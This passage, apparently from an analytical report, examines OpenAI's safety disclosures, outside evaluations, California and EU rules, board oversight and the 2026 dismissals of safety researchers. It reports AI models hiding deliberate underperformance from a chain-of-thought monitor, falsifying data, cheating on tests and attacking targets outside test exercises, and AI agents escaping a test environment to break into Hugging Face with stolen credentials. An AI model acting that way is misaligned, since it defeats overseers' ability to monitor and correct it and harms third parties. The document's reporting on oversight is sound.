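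In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. For models above the High threshold, it also promised information about safeguards. It reserved the right to summarise or redact any of this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The promise covered only "major deployments," and OpenAI decides which deployments are major.

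### Late, mismatched and missing results

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed at programmers, that same week without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model," according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This followed two other recent lapses. In December 2024 OpenAI published a safety report whose test results came from a different version of the model than the one it had deployed. In early 2025 it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card.

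The first two lapses may have done little harm, since two versions of a model can behave almost identically and a late card is still useful to researchers. But readers of the mismatched report couldn't tell how much the versions differed, and nobody outside the company could use the late card to object before the launch.

OpenAI's reply about GPT-4.1 has some merit, because a company that has tested a more capable model for its ability to help build weapons has less reason to repeat every test on a weaker one. But a weaker model can still be more willing to help with something harmful. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so its findings call for some caution, but OpenAI had published no card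 to compare them with.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but found GPT-4.1 and some other OpenAI models more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI had decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card, where this kind of information would normally appear.

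Cross-testing is attractive because a rival has the skill to find problems and no reason to hide them. The rival may have a reason to exaggerate them, although Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that it didn't do so here. Cross-testing also depends on goodwill between competitors, and a 2026 deal for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models collapsed.

OpenAI responded to some of the criticism. When it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

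The timing of outside tests has been another problem. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had supported independent tests of early versions before release since GPT-4. However, it acknowledged in the *GPT-4o System Card* that it had worked with two independent testers, METR and Apollo Research, only after it had deployed the model's text version. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or sabotage the people using them.

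By 2025 outside testers were getting earlier access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given assessors both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR complained of having relatively little time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. METR still found that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and thought that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

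Gaps continued into 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### The card for GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to publish details of its safety tests at launch. It did so on September 3, 2026, in a very long system card that includes many unfavorable findings.

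The worst result OpenAI discloses concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's monitoring systems check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the model doesn't control what it writes there. To test for control, OpenAI told its models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. On reasoning of about the same length, GPT-6 Astra followed the rules 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

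OpenAI also told the models to do badly on purpose in a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't mean that it hides its abilities on its own. But the result weakens the rest of the card, because OpenAI's claim that a model is below a danger threshold depends on the model having tried its best.

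OpenAI publishes some unflattering results. It even included the decline in its *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary for general readers.

OpenAI also explains many of its thresholds, so other experts can dispute them. On one set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.78 percent, well above the threshold of 31 percent, which OpenAI based on the scores of human experts. OpenAI admits that it had trouble setting thresholds for the more serious Critical level in biology. It used preliminary ones, based mostly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra fell below them on all four current tests. OpenAI also retired an older test after noticing that some versions of the model had found a hint to the answer in the name of a setting.

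After publication, OpenAI kept a public log of changes to the card. It corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. This is better practice than the mismatched report of 2024.

### What outside testers found

Four outside groups contributed major evaluations to the card, and not all of their results favour OpenAI. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it invented false identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often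 considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so its behaviour on real systems is unclear.

Apollo Research had only three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

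Three days is very little for a model that OpenAI released despite rating it Critical in cybersecurity. UK AISI similarly complained that it ran short of time when studying how easily people could monitor Astra, and couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

The outside evidence on hacking was less alarming than OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's internal experts reported that Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI could have emphasized Irregular's results if it had wanted to play down the risk. It withheld the names of the affected products while their makers worked on fixes, which is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't repeat the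 tests in the meantime.

The fourth group, the nonprofit SecureBio, received a version of Astra without the usual training to refuse biological questions. This access is valuable because refusals can keep testers from measuring a model's knowledge. SecureBio found that Astra matched or slightly exceeded GPT-5.6 Sol on most of its knowledge tests and was better at reproducing published biological AI models.

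Outsiders can't see the full argument for releasing Astra. OpenAI calls its account of the safeguards a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders used to decide that the model was safe enough. OpenAI has a reason not to publish everything, since some details would help attackers. But a reader who thinks the safeguards are too weak can't tell whether the full report addresses that concern.

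When testers publish separately, the public can compare their findings with OpenAI's account. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published its own results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. With safeguards off and nobody defending the network, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The institute said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

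### What California and the European Union require

In 2025, no law specific to system cards required OpenAI to publish one. California changed that with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

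The company must also publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

It is hard to say whether SB 53 would have required a safety report on GPT-4.1, because that depends partly on how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Secrecy about how a company builds its models can therefore make it harder to check whether the company must publish a safety report.

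The European Union relies more on regulators. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, covering the risks, the tests and the safeguards. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

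In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required protections at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as sabotage or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

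OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these protections only when a model could also work on its own for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The allegation that OpenAI broke the law comes from a campaign group and is not a legal finding.

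The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, under which a company writes the rules it must follow and can benefit from making them vague. It also shows why publishing the rules is worthwhile, as The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card to compare it with.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces older consumer protection laws, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records that no system card would include, and the agency can act if a company has deceived consumers about its safety. The subpoenas don't mean that either company did anything wrong.

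### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally. Risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models working on hard hacking problems went well beyond their assigned task. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test.

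In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI disclosed that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had produced failures that its existing tests had missed. The company suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors that month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

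On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

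Delaying publication can be reasonable. Computer security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they tell the public, because criminals could otherwise exploit it. But a delay would be a problem if OpenAI released a model while an assessor was still waiting to publish a warning about it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. They can also read selected internal tests, transcripts from past training runs and written arguments that a model is safe.

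OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property or other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, but it keeps editorial control and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

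Apollo's agreement is larger, and far better than three days with a nearly finished model. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo also has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

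Many safety researchers, however, told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. OpenAI says that the programme meets its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

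Anthropic has gone further with one assessor, METR. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so OpenAI's pilots may be no worse than some of Anthropic's arrangements. But OpenAI has not announced anything equal to METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

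Documents aren't much use to assessors if employees are afraid to explain them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and one of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI's protocol for the new assessors includes rules on discussions with employees, and how freely those rules let staff talk may matter as much as how many files OpenAI hands over.

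### An assessor who can publish only part of what it sees

An assessor might see everything inside OpenAI but be allowed to publish only part of it. That would count as safety disclosure because a third party has access to the tests, but the public might learn little.

METR has already worked under similar conditions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the most capable internal models of the participating companies and received a wide range of confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

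Such an arrangement can still be useful. Shareholders can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without reading every invoice the auditor checked because the company isn't supposed to edit the opinion. An AI assessor can earn some of the same trust if it reaches its own conclusions and explains where they depend on evidence readers can't see. METR (2025) tried to mark such places in its review of an Anthropic risk report. Transluce and Apollo have secured the right to describe the limits on their work at OpenAI.

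Financial auditors have professional standards and legal duties that AI assessors mostly lack. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is trying to develop proper standards. It published a framework with four levels of assurance in January 2026 and argued that credible audits need deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

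Redacting evidence is much less serious than redacting a conclusion. If OpenAI blacks out the wording of a test, Transluce can still report that the test fails to detect deception. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more restrictive. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's researchers and that the company's tests had missed it, Transluce could not publish that finding. It could warn the public about the test only if it found the same weakness using a released model.

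The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still see the finding, because Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted report and can raise concerns with the committee directly. This is an improvement for the people who are supposed to oversee OpenAI, because they will hear from someone other than the company's executives. Keeping a warning from the public may not matter much if the committee acts on it, but outsiders may never learn of a warning that the committee ignores.

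A government regulator could partly fill this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so the state may learn things about unreleased models that Transluce can't publish. But those summaries come from the company, and the law doesn't require OpenAI to attach the assessor's unredacted report.

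## What OpenAI's board was told and what its staff could say

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from the executives they are supposed to supervise, and they rarely get unedited reports from outsiders like Transluce. Their oversight therefore depends on the executives' candour. Even a board with every legal power it needs can't stop a risky launch if nobody tells it about the launch beforehand.

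OpenAI's board in 2023 is a good test of this because few boards have had more formal power. The nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit company, answered to no shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote.

Executives kept the board informed on some matters. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told the staff and the board but made no public announcement, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers. Two former directors say that at other times executives did not inform the board either.

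### The launch of ChatGPT

Jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched Toner's video deposition on May 6, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, and she described this as one example of a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight.

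Altman replied that the board already knew about the chat project and that the technology wasn't new. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who later joined the board, gave his reply some support in The Economist in 2024, writing that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for more than eight months when ChatGPT came out.

Both accounts can be true. The directors could have known that OpenAI was working on a chat product without knowing that it would launch that week. Executives may also have thought the release too minor to mention, since few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. The launch is therefore weak evidence that Altman deceived anyone, but better evidence for Toner's narrower complaint about inadequate processes, because a board that wants to hear about important releases needs a rule for which ones executives must report.

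### Why the board fired Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI announced that the board had removed Altman. The board had six members. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, made the decision without the other two, Altman and Brockman. They said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities.

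In a podcast interview six months later, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well the processes were working. She also said that he hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked.

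OpenAI has said that Altman owned the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it. But directors can't manage a possible conflict of interest they don't know about. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its policies on identifying and preventing such conflicts. The committee wanted to know whether money given to charity could raise the value of other companies in which an executive or director has a stake.

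Sutskever supplied much of the written evidence. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, who has also given evidence about a disputed safety review. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on her accounts without checking all of them, and said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

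This weakens the board's case, although directors who distrust their chief executive have few other ways to find out what he is doing. But the complaints don't rest on one person. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity in their trial testimony, though the jury never had to decide whether they were right.

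### Why the directors lost the staff's support

Toner has said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. But they also said almost nothing after the announcement, when secrecy no longer served that purpose.

The day after the board fired Altman, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the board had not acted in response to "malfeasance" or to anything about the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Within days, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to a forum comment, *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*. The signatories complained that the directors had "never provided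 any written evidence" for their allegations, despite many requests. Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed, and Altman soon returned.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman, offers one explanation for the silence. The directors felt they couldn't reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Murati then joined the employees who were demanding Altman's return.

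Protecting a source is a decent reason to withhold some evidence, but the directors could have described the Startup Fund without exposing anyone. They asked employees to accept an accusation of poor candour while explaining very little themselves.

The letter is not good evidence that Altman had been candid, because most of its signers couldn't know what he had told the board. They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale.

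### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, supervised the work. WilmerHale interviewed former directors and executives and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings that was only a few paragraphs long.

WilmerHale blamed the firing on a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The directors had acted hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, it found, and although they had acted within their broad discretion, his conduct "did not mandate removal."

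This finding is narrower than the exoneration Altman's supporters often take it to be. A chief executive can mislead a board in ways that would justify firing him but not require it. OpenAI didn't say in the summary whether Altman had misled the directors about the Startup Fund or about safety processes, and it kept the interviews and detailed findings private. There are ordinary reasons for keeping them private, since witnesses speak more freely in confidence and a company may want to preserve its legal privilege. But OpenAI could still have answered the main allegations one by one without naming the witnesses.

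Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." Writing in The Economist, Taylor and Summers rejected the two former directors' claims and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in about six months of almost daily contact with the company. Their testimony is useful evidence of how he treated the new board, but he had just lost his job for several days in a dispute about his candour, so it is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous directors.

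After the review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, as long as employees feel free to use it.

### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that could forbid them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

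OpenAI could put pressure on departing employees because much of their pay was equity that vested over several years. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave, but OpenAI's documents required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose it. A general release is usually a promise not to sue. The one OpenAI presented also barred them from disparaging the company or revealing that the agreement existed. An employee who had accepted the equity years earlier might not see those terms until the last week of the job.

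Someone who signed and later spoke out also faced legal risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, reproduces clauses from the agreements that make breaking the non-disparagement promise grounds for liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur."

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, though he thought this meant giving up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

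Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision, should have known, and was "genuinely embarrassed." Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. This doesn't prove that he lied, because people sign long documents without reading every clause. But if he didn't know about the provision, the board could not have learned about it from him.

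OpenAI withdrew the terms within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from their non-disparagement obligations unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. OpenAI apparently never cancelled anyone's equity, but this is only a partial defence, because the threat would have worked best on the people who signed and said nothing.

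### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were legal.

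They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- They should let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support a culture of open criticism, while protecting trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

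The last commitment is the most controversial because it would leave an employee to judge when the other channels had failed. A mistaken employee could publish information that helped a competitor or a criminal. To limit this danger, the signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

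Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling the company reckless without giving many details. This is a fair complaint about the letter as evidence of danger, although people who say their contracts gag them can hardly be expected to list examples. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its hotline and the board's new Safety and Security Committee.

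In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from reporting problems to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements and of any requests from employees to make disclosures, according to the Longterm Wiki. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

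### Disputes over economic research

Managers can also limit what employees say publicly, without any signed agreement, by deciding not to publish certain research. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous people, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research about AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources linked the change to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

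OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal memo that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, it should build solutions and not only publish research about problems. A spokesperson said the economics team did rigorous work and that OpenAI had expanded its scope.

Kwon's argument is a reasonable basis for deciding what to work on, but not for holding back a finished study, since governments need to know about job losses whether or not OpenAI has a solution. It is unclear from the reporting whether OpenAI was choosing projects or withholding finished work. A list of the studies the team proposed and finished, with managers' reasons for rejecting any of them, would clarify this. Without one, the claim that OpenAI steered its research toward advocacy rests mainly on anonymous sources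 and one economist's parting message.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked on some of its most sensitive safety problems. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

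OpenAI was already under pressure over how much it had told the investigators. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. OpenAI had given information to two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

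News of the firings broke on October 1. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a four-page letter defending themselves, and OpenAI responded that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

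The three give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

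They also deny leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to the news site The Information. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

According to reports later that month, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The three say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

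Disappearing messages don't prove much, because many people who work on security use them routinely and the setting doesn't show what somebody wrote. But they remove evidence that could clear an innocent person, and using them can conflict with a company's duty to preserve records when it faces lawsuits.

In an earlier, partly similar case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that he had earlier annoyed executives by sending the board a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, but warns that this is only his side. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The two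 disputes suggest that OpenAI and its safety staff have disagreed for years about what an employee may show to an outside expert, but they don't establish that OpenAI has a policy of punishing critics.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. These warnings may be more important for the board than the dismissals. OpenAI did not mention them when it answered an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, in August.

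The employees seem to have been right about monitoring. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring systems had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. The staff did speak up, and the executives heard them. The important question for the board's oversight is whether anyone passed the warning to the Safety and Security Committee.

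### What the law now protects

California's SB 53 gives some AI employees protection that the "Right to Warn" signatories lacked in 2024. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't use a contract to stop them from making certain reports, or retaliate against them for making one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

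An employee who sues must first show that a protected report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports made through it with officers and directors at least quarterly, so a chief executive can no longer lawfully keep all such complaints from the board.

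This part of SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not those who tell only METR, Redwood or a journalist. Even if OpenAI fired Korbak because of what he told METR about safety, it might not help him unless he had also reported his concerns through a protected route. Other laws protect staff who report suspected crimes to the government, and SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the SEC, but neither gives staff a general right to brief outside experts.

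The attorney general may need such reports. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, although it also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an employee who knows about the undisclosed incidents could tell the state more than OpenAI has.

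### Confidentiality or silencing

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some secrets, especially the designs of models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. It also has reason to worry about spying, since police arrested one of its engineers in October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

A fair confidentiality rule protects particular information, such as model designs, customers' data or unpatched security flaws. It applies equally to people who praise the company and people who criticise it, and it leaves them some way to report a danger. The 2024 exit agreements did not meet this standard, because a former employee could break the non-disparagement promise by expressing an unfavourable opinion based only on public facts. OpenAI's policy on sensitive information might meet it. The company is entitled to dismiss a safety researcher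 who gives away a model design, even if the researcher meant well.

The dismissals are harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what any of the three shared. The most useful evidence would be the messages and files, if they still exist, and the terms on which OpenAI authorised METR and Redwood to receive information. If Korbak sent METR only what its investigation required, OpenAI punished him for doing his job. If Greenblatt received model designs that Redwood had no permission to see, OpenAI's account is much stronger. The IT department's records should show whether and when Wang asked it to remove her access to the executive's email.

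It would also matter whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches when no safety dispute was involved, and when it began investigating these three. An investigation that began after they raised objections would look worse than one that began with a suspected leak. OpenAI could show this evidence to the Safety and Security Committee without publishing secrets, and the committee could then tell staff whether it agreed with the dismissals.

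## Microsoft's contractual rights and the AGI clause

Contracts can limit what even a well-informed board can do. From 2019 onward, OpenAI signed agreements with Microsoft that governed where it bought computing power, who could sell its models and whether it could change its structure. But one term, the AGI clause, was supposed to free OpenAI from some of its obligations to Microsoft once OpenAI's technology became powerful enough.

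Neither company has published the agreements in full. The best public account of the early ones is a January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman* (available on FindLaw), in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out facts the parties did not dispute.

### Cloud exclusivity, the model licence and the revenue share

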